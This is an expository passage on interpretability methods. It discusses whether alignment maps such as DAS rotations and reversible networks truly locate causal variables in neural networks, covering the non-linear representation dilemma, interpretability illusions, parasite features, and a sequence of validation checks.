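The general proof follows the same steps. Injectivity makes all the states distinguishable to the map. For every mixture of coordinates, the reachability assumption guarantees a state that gives the right answer, and states close to it give that answer too. These nearby states are uncountable, so a countable set of mixtures can't use them all. The leftover coordinate in each layer carries the information that later variables need. If the base and source inputs are the same, the swap changes nothing and the network gives its ordinary answer, so the theorem requires a network that solves the task.

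### Can gradient descent find such maps?

The proof shows only that a suitable map exists. To see whether training finds one, Sutter and colleagues used reversible residual networks as alignment maps. Such a network splits the activation vector into two halves, a and b, and computes

$$a' = a + F(b), \qquad b' = b + G(a'),$$

where F and G are small neural networks. We can undo this step by subtraction, first computing b = b′ − G(a′) and then a = a′ − F(b), so the map is invertible even if F and G are not. Adding more steps, or making F and G wider, makes the map more flexible.

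The researchers first tested hierarchical equality, using networks with three hidden layers of 16 neurons. They trained each map on 1.28 million swaps and measured IIA on 10,000 others. With rotations, the IIA for the two equality relations was much lower in the third layer than in the first, as in the original experiments. It was nearly perfect in every layer with a ten-step reversible map.

So we can no longer use the drop across layers to tell where the network represents the relations. The earlier explanation, that the network has merged the two relations by the later layers, could still be correct, because a flexible map can recompute both relations from a layer that retains traces of the whole input.

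The maps also worked on randomly initialized networks. In the first layer of such a network, the most flexible map reached an IIA of over 80% in the best of five runs, whereas rotations had stayed at chance in untrained networks of this size. Simpler maps reached high scores only as the network was trained. In untrained networks, the later layers were easier to align than the earlier ones, while with rotations in trained networks, the earlier layers are easier to align.

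### Language models that can't do the task

The second task was indirect object identification, as in the earlier GPT-2 example with Mary and John. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. The algorithm outputs B for ABAB and A for ABBA.

Sutter and colleagues searched the middle layer of Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the 160-million and 410-million models learn the task. Yet the non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size, and the alignment was perfect when the weights were random. The two smallest models scored lower after full training than before. The researchers suggest that training had squeezed these models' activations into a few directions, which made the necessary information harder to recover.

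They also followed the 410-million-parameter model through training. The model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but a map with eight reversible steps had a near-perfect IIA throughout, including at initialization. A four-step map did almost as well, apart from a dip at training step 1,000. One- and two-step maps reached a perfect score only later in training. Rotations came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy on the task.

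The theorem doesn't cover models that fail the task, but the toy example suggests why the maps succeed on them anyway. The network's ordinary answer constrains the map only when a swap leaves the state unchanged, as it does when base and source are the same input. Such pairs are rare in a random sample. For any other pair, a flexible map can send the mixed coordinates to a state that gives the right answer.

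### Why one algorithm still failed

The third algorithm for hierarchical equality stores the first object, w. Its IIA stayed near 50% whether the alignment map used individual neurons, rotations or reversible networks. The theorem seems to predict a perfect alignment here too, so Sutter and colleagues checked whether the network had lost the identity of w. They found no two identical hidden states among 1.28 million inputs, and got the same result with ten different random seeds.

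But the information had become hard to use. The table gives the smallest distance the researchers found between two inputs or hidden states, separately for pairs whose inputs had the same values for both equality relations and pairs whose inputs did not.

| Place | Same relations | Different relations |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.085 | 0.16 |
| Layer 1 | 0.00057 | 0.011 |
| Layer 2 | 0.00045 | 0.012 |
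| Layer 3 | 0.00033 | 0.015 |

At the input, the second distance is about twice the first, but in layer 3 it is about 45 times the first. The network has pushed inputs with the same relations close together, so a map has to magnify tiny differences to tell their objects apart.

The reversible network was probably not flexible enough to do this. With the full training set, its IIA stayed at or below 55% even on the training swaps. With only 1,000 training swaps, it reached over 99% on those swaps, presumably by memorizing them. A low or high score can therefore reflect how flexible the map is. It would have been wrong to take the 50% as evidence that the network discards w, at least in the strict sense that its hidden states still differ.

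*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) cites the difficulty of learning such maps in its discussion of the theorem. This is right about the first object, but for the equality relations and the language models, gradient descent can learn some of these maps quite easily. So the reply that existence doesn't imply learnability answers only part of the objection.

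### An old problem with probes

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting choice the non-linear representation dilemma. An experimenter who allows only rotations may miss a variable that the network uses, but one who allows any map can find any variable, so finding it is not evidence that the network uses it. Between these extremes, a more complex map usually gives a higher IIA, and there is no agreed way to decide how much complexity to accept for the extra accuracy.

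Researchers had the same debate earlier about probes. If a layer is injective, its activations determine the input, so a sufficiently powerful probe can compute any property of the input from them. Some researchers therefore preferred simple probes, but they never agreed on how simple a probe should be.

Interventions test whether changing the activations also changes the output, which avoids the problem as long as the experimenter can't tailor the change to the desired output. But an alignment map has an inverse that writes the new activations, and in the toy example we stored the algorithm's answers in that inverse. An unrestricted map can therefore both do the decoding and produce the effect on the output.

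### Does generalization solve it?

The most promising reply is that a lookup table fails on new inputs. The table for the "and" network covers only four inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe the construction in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting.

Their learned maps did better than a table, since the reported scores come from swaps that were not used in training. But the training and test prompts for the language models used the same names, and when the researchers tested a map on new names, its IIA was low. An ordinary held-out set was therefore too easy a test. Experimenters using flexible maps should hold out whole names or objects, as *RAVEL* does with entities, or vary the wording and format of the task.

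Geiger, Harding and Icard turn this into a more general account of what makes an alignment explanatory. Philosophers have long debated when a physical system implements a computation. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, on a naive definition, implementation is trivial. David Chalmers replied that the system's parts must also have the causal relations the computation requires. Geiger, Harding and Icard see the new theorem as a stronger version of the triviality argument, because unrestricted maps meet causal requirements of this kind.

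They accept the conclusion. On their definition, a network implements an algorithm relative to a class of permitted maps. If the class includes every map, the networks covered by the theorem implement every algorithm for the task they perform. They still consider this meaningful, because anyone who has the map can control the network through the algorithm's variables. In our example, an experimenter could set M and get the predicted output.

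However, they argue that such an implementation may explain very little. We usually want to know how a system will behave on new inputs or after further training, as well as on a fixed list of inputs. Suppose a child can say whether the relation between two shapes is the same as the relation between two faces. If the child does this with the two-comparison algorithm, we should expect the child to succeed when arrows replace the faces, provided the child can tell the arrows apart. An alignment that holds only for the original pictures would not support this prediction.

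They cite work by Huang and others as evidence that good alignments help with prediction. Huang and others located variables with linear maps and used them to predict how a model would do on variants of a task, such as the price-bracket task with prices in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. I think predicting behavior on such variants is a better standard than IIA on random held-out pairs. It also rules out the untrained language models, because an algorithm that gives the right answers can't predict the behavior of a model that gets them wrong.

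The standard is less decisive when a network solves the task and two algorithms predict the same ordinary outputs. The experimenter then needs swaps to tell the algorithms apart, and has to decide which new swaps count as a fair test. A map that works for new names might still fail for longer sentences, which could mean that the map was spurious or only that the network handles longer sentences differently.

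### Penalties and controls

Another option is to penalize a map for its complexity. The lookup table for the "and" network needs 12 extra entries for four inputs, and N² − N for N inputs. The rotation that aligns p needs one angle, regardless of the number of inputs. A penalty on the length of the map's description would therefore reject large lookup tables but allow a short non-linear rule.

Sutter and colleagues list several such proposals from the probing debate. One plots accuracy against complexity instead of choosing a single probe. Another uses minimum description length, which adds the number of bits needed to describe the probe to the number needed to encode its errors. But any penalty needs a measure of complexity. We could count a map's layers or parameters, or measure how much data it needs, and these measures may rank the same two maps differently. We would also have to decide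 how large a gain in IIA justifies an extra layer. Geiger, Harding and Icard point to evidence that people and neural networks both favor compressible solutions. This is a reason to prefer short descriptions, but it doesn't determine which description language to use.

Control tasks are easier to apply. CausalGym used them to measure how readily a method could produce arbitrary answers. The untrained models in these experiments can serve as a similar control. For the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the eight-step map scores nearly 100% both before and after training, so its score is not evidence of what the model learned. For the two smallest models, the map scores higher before training than after. A rotation passes this control on the largest model because it scores well only after training.

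Even when a control of this kind shows that a result is uninformative, the variable may still be present. Suppose a trained network stores a variable in a non-linear form, and a map that captures it scores just as well on an untrained network. The difference between the two scores would be zero, and the experimenter would miss the variable. To find it, they would need a map flexible enough to capture that form but too limited to succeed on the untrained network.

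One way to get such a map is to start from a specific guess about how the network encodes information. The onion intervention, for example, has much less freedom than a general reversible network. Wurgaft and colleagues propose another possibility, coordinates on curved surfaces. Geiger, Harding and Icard expect that researchers will have to deal with such geometries, and that the right class of maps may differ between systems and tasks. Sutter and colleagues also recommend choosing the class case by case. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) urges the field to do more deep theoretical work, and a justified rule for choosing the class of maps would be a useful place to start.

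### What the theorem implies about linear encoding

Restricting the map to rotations blocks the lookup-table construction, because a rotation can't send each mixture of coordinates to a state we choose. The restriction doesn't rule out every false alignment, and the next section covers ones that use only linear maps.

The theorem's assumptions would hold whether a network stored every variable in a linear subspace or none of them, so the theorem does not support the linear representation hypothesis, even though linear maps avoid the problem it describes. Which restriction matches how the network encodes its variables is an empirical question.

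The training curves of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model seem to support the linear hypothesis more directly. Rotations improved along with the model's accuracy, as we would expect if it gradually learned a linear encoding. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to favor the linear hypothesis here, but that they can't justify the intuition formally. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have supplied part of the solution themselves. The one- and two-step reversible maps improved during training too, which suggests that a rising score may only show that a map is too weak to solve the task without using what the network has learned.

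Geiger, Harding and Icard report that no one has yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. This is some evidence for linear encoding, though most searches could only have found linear representations.

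## Checking that the network uses the subspace found

A swap changes the network's answer only if the source and the base differ along the swapped direction and the later layers respond to a change along it. Both conditions hold if the network stores the variable along that direction. But they can also hold if the swapped direction is a mixture of one direction that separates the inputs and an unrelated one that affects the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described this problem as an interpretability illusion.

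### A swap that works for the wrong reason

Their smallest example is a network with one input x, three hidden neurons and one output:

$$h = (x,\;0,\;x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The output always equals the input. The third neuron carries this value. The first neuron also varies with the input, but the output doesn't depend on it, so Makelov and colleagues call its direction causally disconnected. The second neuron is dormant, meaning it is 0 for every input, though the output would change if this neuron took another value.

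With base x = 1 and source x = 5, swapping the third neuron gives the state (1, 0, 5) and the correct output of 5. Swapping the first or the second neuron alone leaves the output at 1. The diagonal between those two neurons is w = (0.71, 0.71, 0). The source and base states differ by (4, 0, 4), whose component along w is 2.83, so swapping along w adds (2, 2, 0) to the base state. The new state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

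This swap gives the right output for every pair of inputs, so its IIA is 100%, but it never changes the neuron that carries the value. It takes the difference between the inputs from the first neuron and changes the output through the second, which no ordinary input activates.

### A direction inside a feed-forward block

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2, on the task with Mary and John. Each layer of GPT-2 has a feed-forward block that expands a token's vector from 768 numbers to 3,072, one per neuron, then multiplies the result by a matrix to return to 768. This matrix must have a null space of at least 2,304 dimensions, which it sends to zero. These dimensions are causally disconnected, because changes along them don't affect the block's output.

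An earlier analysis of GPT-2 by Wang and others found that the block in layer 8 contributes almost nothing to this task. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless trained DAS on that block, with k = 1, to find the variable that records which name comes first. They also trained it on the residual stream after layer 8. The test sentences had new names, objects, places and wording. Each base differed from its source only in the order of the names, so a successful swap should make GPT-2 give the wrong name.

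The table shows how much each swap reduced the log-odds of the right name over the wrong one, where 100% means the average log-odds fell to zero. The last column gives the share of swaps after which GPT-2 gave the wrong name.

| What the swap replaces | Fall in log-odds | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Block: all neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Block: DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Block: DAS direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
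| Residual stream: whole vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream: DAS direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: DAS direction without its unread part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping the whole block made GPT-2 slightly more confident in the right name, but swapping one direction inside it removed almost half of the log-odds. Most of that effect disappeared without the direction's null-space part, even though swapping that part alone does not affect the output. The three-neuron network showed the same pattern. The direction's two parts were also similar in length (0.65 and 0.75), and an equal mixture gives the strongest effect of this kind.

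The direction in the residual stream behaved differently. According to the earlier analysis, three attention heads in layers 9 and 10 are mainly responsible for finding the right name. They read only 192 of the stream's 768 dimensions to determine where to attend. Removing the part of the DAS direction that these heads can't read had little effect. The researchers also computed, without DAS, the direction to which the heads' attention is most sensitive. Its cosine with the DAS direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 expected for random directions.

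The researchers also gave the feed-forward block random weights and trained DAS on its neurons. To keep the model working, they kept the real block's output and added only the change produced by the swap. The new direction reduced the log-odds even more than the original one. The random weights were not trained to store the variable, so the effect must depend on the block's position. A block between the layers that write a variable and those that read it receives the variable through the residual stream, and its output matrix can write in any direction. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect most such blocks to contain a misleading direction.

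They found similar directions for facts in GPT2-XL, a larger model. A swap along a single direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the swap failed when they removed the direction's null-space part. They also showed that a well-known method of editing facts, which makes a small change to a block's output matrix, has nearly the same effect as this kind of intervention. That would explain why researchers can edit a fact in layers that don't appear to store it.

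### Is it an illusion?

Wu and colleagues replied that these are ordinary facts about distributed representations. (Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the later conference version of the paper it answers.) They mainly argued that a good direction can have a null-space part too. The earlier layers determine the directions in which the activations vary, and nothing keeps those directions out of the null space of the next matrix.

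They illustrate this with the third neuron in the small network, which everyone agrees is the right answer. Its direction is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). If we put only the second part into the swap formula, the output rises from 1 to 1.8, instead of to 5. By this test, the correct direction would count as an illusion.

However, the result depends on whether the remaining part, which has length 0.45, is rescaled to length 1, as the swap formula assumes. Makelov and colleagues in effect rescale it, because they swap along the line it spans. With rescaling, the swap adds (0, 1.6, 0.8) and the output is 5, so the failure disappears, whereas Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make it worse.

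The misleading diagonal now passes as well. The output is a single weighted sum, so removing the null space leaves the same single direction for both candidates. We therefore can't use the small network to check whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in this case, because a rotation of the hidden layer swaps the roles of the directions.

Wu and colleagues also object to measuring success by the fall in log-odds. They reproduced the results and found an IIA of only about 4% in the block, which they would count as a failed search. The log-odds can fall by a large percentage when the probabilities hardly change. If the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, for example, the log-odds fall by about 50%. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that GPT-2 spreads the signal over several components. One component may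 be unable to change the answer, but three that each remove half of the log-odds could do so together. When a 100-dimensional subspace replaced the single direction in the block, it removed 62% of the log-odds and changed 13% of the answers.

The criticism of the experiments on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A trivial algorithm that returns the source's answer makes the same prediction, so success on this test is unsurprising. This objection doesn't apply to the task with names, where the test sentences were new.

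Both sides expect such directions to be common in feed-forward blocks, and both found the better alignment in the residual stream. They disagree about how to interpret the directions in the blocks. Makelov and colleagues concede that a block could contain two real representations of the variable whose effects normally cancel, so that swapping one reveals its effect. Wu and colleagues would find a well-supported case of this interesting. Makelov and colleagues think the same cancellation is unlikely to occur in block after block, and the experiment with random weights supports them. There is no agreed definition of the true mechanism that could settle the disagreement. But on either view, a direction in a block that contributes almost nothing is a poor explanation of how GPT-2 chooses the name on ordinary inputs.

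### How far a rotation can push

These swaps turn a difference along one direction into movement along another, but orthogonality limits the size of that movement. Suppose the source and base states differ only by D along a unit vector u, while the later layers respond to changes along a perpendicular unit vector s. The swap moves the state by P(Du), where P = WWᵀ is the projection onto the subspace.

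Let Q = 2P − I. This matrix keeps the part of a vector that lies inside the subspace and reverses the rest, so it preserves lengths. Since P = ½(I + Q) and s is perpendicular to u, the movement along s is

$$s^{\top}P(Du) = \frac{D}{2}\,(s^{\top}u + s^{\top}Qu) = \frac{D}{2}\,s^{\top}Qu \;\le\; \frac{D}{2}.$$

The last step holds because s and Qu both have length 1. The bound doesn't depend on the dimension k, so a larger subspace can't move the state any farther. A swap along the diagonal between u and s reaches this bound. The equal mixture comes from Makelov and colleagues, who prove the corresponding result for a single direction.

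In practice, two states also differ in other ways. If Δ is their whole difference, the same argument gives a limit of ½(|Δ| + s·Δ). The first term allows a spurious push of up to half the length of Δ, and the second accounts for any difference the states already have along s.

A general linear map has no such limit, because it can read along one vector r and write along another vector w:

$$h^{*} = h_{\text{base}} + (r\cdot\Delta)\,w, \qquad r\cdot w = 1.$$

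If we choose r = u and w = u + λs, then r · w = 1 for every λ, and the swap moves the state by λD along s. We can make this movement as large as we like by choosing λ.

For example, write each state as (a, b), where a is measured along u and b along s. The base is (−1, 0) and the source is (1, 0), so D = 2, and the answer changes only if b reaches 3. The best rotation gives (0, 1), which falls short. With λ = 1.5, the general map gives (1, 3). Its coordinates are a and b − 1.5a, and the swap raises a by 2 while holding b − 1.5a fixed, so b rises by 3.

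A rotation therefore avoids this kind of error only if the required push is more than half the difference between the inputs. If D were 8 in this example, a rotation could push b to 4 and change the answer. The directions along which the inputs differ most are most likely to mislead DAS.

### Parasite features

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues extend the problem to unrelated directions. They imagine taking a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects and adding one neuron. The neuron is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones, and it has no outgoing connections, so the model's behavior doesn't change. But an alignment map can combine this neuron with the direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Swapping the combination between "the man" and "the woman" then changes "is" to "are", as though the verb's number depended on the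 subject's gender.

They call such an alignment a parasite feature and regard Makelov's illusion as a special case. A parasite feature can exist without a disconnected or dormant direction. For example, the model may use gender to choose pronouns and the other direction to choose verb forms, as long as it doesn't use gender to control the other direction.

Their theorem gives conditions under which a linear map can always make this connection. Along the separating direction, the two classes of input must lie on opposite sides of zero, at a distance of more than δ_disc. Along the steering direction, the output must be of one kind above a threshold δ_steer and of the other kind below −δ_steer. Finally, each class must be compact enough. For perpendicular directions, the map works if it amplifies the difference by a factor λ such that

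$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\max}+\delta_{\text{steer}}}{2\,\delta_{\text{disc}}} \;<\; \lambda \;<\; \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}}{\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}}.$$

Here ε_max is the largest distance of any ordinary state from zero along the steering direction, ε_gap is the smallest distance between an ordinary state and a threshold, and ε_spread is the largest difference within a class along the separating direction. The lower limit ensures that a swap between classes crosses the threshold, and the upper limit ensures that a swap within a class doesn't.

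Suppose δ_disc is 0.9, ε_spread is 0.2, every ordinary state lies within 0.1 of zero along the steering direction, and δ_steer is 3. Then λ can be anything between about 1.7 (3.1/1.8) and 14.5 (2.9/0.2). The condition allows this wide range without requiring any connection between the two properties.

For rotations, Sutter and colleagues prove a similar theorem with stricter conditions. The map can no longer choose λ, so the inputs themselves must be far enough apart: δ_disc has to exceed ε_max + δ_steer. In the example, 0.9 is much less than 3.1, and the theorem doesn't apply. The classes would have to be more than 6.2 apart to guarantee a push past 3, which is the factor of one half again. (The printed proof subtracts the steering direction where its definitions require adding it, but changing the sign repairs the argument.)

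This work doesn't formally define "unrelated". Sutter and colleagues suggest two signs that properties are unrelated. Either they are independent in the data, or moving along one direction doesn't shift the output boundary along the other. The first clearly holds for a subject's gender and a verb's number. It is less clear for a carry and the sum it belongs to, where the case depends more on experiments.

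### Gender, carries and sentiment

The experiments used a family of maps only slightly larger than the rotations. Each map rotates the whole activation vector, then applies a general linear map to the first two coordinates. The swap replaces the first of the resulting coordinates. For comparison, the researchers also trained ordinary rotations with k = 1. They ran all the searches in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues had thought illusions were less likely.

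A test in Pythia-1B used 400 training pairs of sentences in which a feminine subject was supposed to call for a plural verb. On new pairs, the larger family of maps made gender determine whether the verb was singular or plural, with strong effects across the layers. Rotations had a weaker effect.

The second task was the carry in two-digit addition, on which rotations had failed in Llama-3.1-8B. The larger family succeeded, most clearly in layer 20. To test whether this meant that the model stores a carry in a way that rotations can't isolate, the researchers repeated the search. They kept the distinction between sums with and without a carry, but trained the swap to change the answer by a different amount, such as 3, instead of the 10 that a carry adds. The swap worked for every number from 1 to 10, with an accuracy of at least 96.6%. No sensible method of addition has a carry that adds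 3, so success with 10 is not good evidence of a carry either.

They also removed the plane that contains the two coordinates by setting the activation's component in it to zero. Accuracy on addition was then 98.8%, compared with 99.1% before and an average of 99.12% when they removed random planes. If the last digits are random, about 45% of sums have a carry, so a network that could no longer distinguish these sums from the others should get about half of its answers wrong.

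The removal test can miss a part that the network uses because, as Sutter and colleagues note, a network can sometimes compensate for a missing part. *Arithmetic in the Wild* placed most of Llama's addition in layer 18, so by layer 20 the model may no longer use a carry that it computed earlier. The result is evidence that this plane isn't part of the mechanism from layer 20 onwards. It doesn't show that Llama never represents a carry, and the researchers mention that the model might still do so non-linearly.

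To see how the alignments worked, they moved test prompts to points all over the plane and recorded how the output changed. For both gender and the carry, the two classes of input lay apart along one diagonal, in a region where the output stayed the same. The regions where the output changed lay in opposite directions along the other diagonal. In the plot for real subject-verb agreement, however, singular subjects already lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural subjects in the region that produces plural ones.

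The strong spurious alignments in Pythia and Llama needed more than a rotation, as the bound would lead us to expect. In GPT-2 Medium, however, a rotation alone gave gender considerable influence over the verb. Sutter and colleagues repeated the gender task in that model and in Qwen2-1.5B, measuring the change in log-odds between verb forms. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best layer scored 2.83 with the larger family and 2.03 with a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the scores were 2.46 and 2.53. A score of 2.5 multiplies the odds by about 12. For comparison, the larger family scored 4.3, a factor of about 74, for real number agreement in Pythia. Sutter and colleagues leave open whether the rotation in GPT-2 Medium had found a parasite feature, but the result is a reason not to assume that rotations are immune to spurious alignments.

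### Activations outside their normal range

A spurious swap often puts the network in a state that ordinary inputs don't produce, as with the dormant neuron. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* argues that this happens with most interventions, including good ones. Suppose the ordinary states fill a disc of radius r around the origin. If we take the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r), we get (r, r), which is about 1.4r from the origin and therefore outside the disc. The same happens with every shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the swapped axes.

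The "and" network fits this exception. Once we rotate the axes to match the sides of its square, every swap leads from one corner to another. Swapping the first neuron instead can produce (0.60, 0.94), which isn't a corner.

Real networks seldom have such tidy states. The researchers compared ordinary activations with those altered by three common methods, including Boundless DAS. With each method, the altered activations as a group differed from ordinary ones by more than the ordinary ones differed among themselves. The researchers stress that this doesn't invalidate the methods. The experimenter may even want some difference. Placing Paris in Japan, for example, requires a combination of facts that no accurate description of Paris would produce.

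A departure v from the network's ordinary states is harmless to a claim about the output if adding v to any ordinary state leaves the output unchanged. It may still matter for a claim about an intermediate step, because v could change the next layer in a way that a later layer cancels. Harmful departures activate a pathway that ordinary inputs leave unused. The output may then agree with the hypothesis for the wrong reason, or the network's behavior may change in ways that the experiment doesn't measure.

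One remedy is to add a term to the training loss that keeps the altered activations close to ordinary ones. In a Boundless DAS experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, this brought the activations closer to ordinary ones without lowering the accuracy of the swaps. A variant that constrains only the directions assigned to variables improved results on unfamiliar inputs in small synthetic tasks. Such a loss should help most against dormant directions. It is less certain to prevent parasite features because, as Sutter and colleagues point out, the model may reach the altered state normally on different inputs. For example, a state that leads to a plural verb is normal after a plural subject.

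### Checks, in order

The first two checks test whether the search could have succeeded without the variable. If it could have, a high IIA is weak evidence that the network uses the subspace, and the experimenter should restrict the search before going further. The other checks test the particular subspace that the search found.

1. Run the same search on an untrained network of the same size, with the same k and the same amount of training. The size matters because IIA rose above chance in the very wide untrained networks that Geiger and colleagues tried. To test one component, the experimenter can randomize only its weights, as Makelov and colleagues did. A high score shows that the search can create the variable itself. A low score rules out less, because a parasite feature may use directions that the network acquired in training, such as the one for the number of a verb.

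2. Search for nonsense variables in the trained network. One way is to keep the property of the input and change its effect, as with a carry worth 3. Another is to keep the effect and change the property. Sutter and colleagues did this with reviews in Llama, where they trained a swap to control the predicted sentiment according to whether the review was about food or entertainment. It made the intended label about 37 times more likely relative to the other. If a nonsense variable scores about as well as the real one, the real one's score is not evidence that the network uses it. The nonsense property should separate the inputs as clearly as the real one does, since otherwise it may fail simply because the map has too little difference to work with.

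3. Test the alignment on new names, words and sentence templates. This reveals whether the map has memorized its training examples, which Makelov and colleagues found to be a real danger when they trained DAS on only a few names. It would also expose a direction that works for a single pair of facts. It won't reliably expose an illusion or a parasite feature. The direction in GPT-2's feed-forward block had its effect on new names and a new template, and the swap between food and entertainment worked with nouns and adjectives that weren't in the training set. The separating and steering directions are general features of the network, so a spurious combination of them can generalize too.

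4. Remove the subspace and see whether the network can still do the task. The experimenter should compare the result with the removal of random subspaces of the same size, and work out in advance which answers would go wrong without the variable. If those answers fail and others don't, the network probably needs the subspace. If nothing changes, it probably doesn't, unless another part has compensated. A general loss of accuracy is hard to interpret, especially for a large subspace, which may contain much besides the variable. Inside a feed-forward block, it also helps to swap the whole block between inputs that differ only in the variable. If that has no effect but swapping a subspace does, the subspace is suspect. Removal is no use for a task that the network can't do in the first place, such as making verbs agree with gender.

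5. Plot the ordinary inputs together with the regions that produce each output. In a faithful alignment, the inputs already lie in the regions that match their values of the variable, so a swap moves a state from one group of inputs towards the other. If all the inputs lie in one region and the swap pushes them out of it, the alignment has probably joined two unrelated directions. When k = 1, the plot needs a second axis, and the direction to which the later layers are most sensitive is a natural choice. Makelov and colleagues measured their feed-forward block's output along the direction that the attention heads read. Before the swap, the two name orders hardly differed along it, and afterwards they differed strongly. Of the five checks, this one comes closest to showing whether the same direction separates the inputs and steers the output. But it shows only two dimensions, and the experimenter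 has to choose them.
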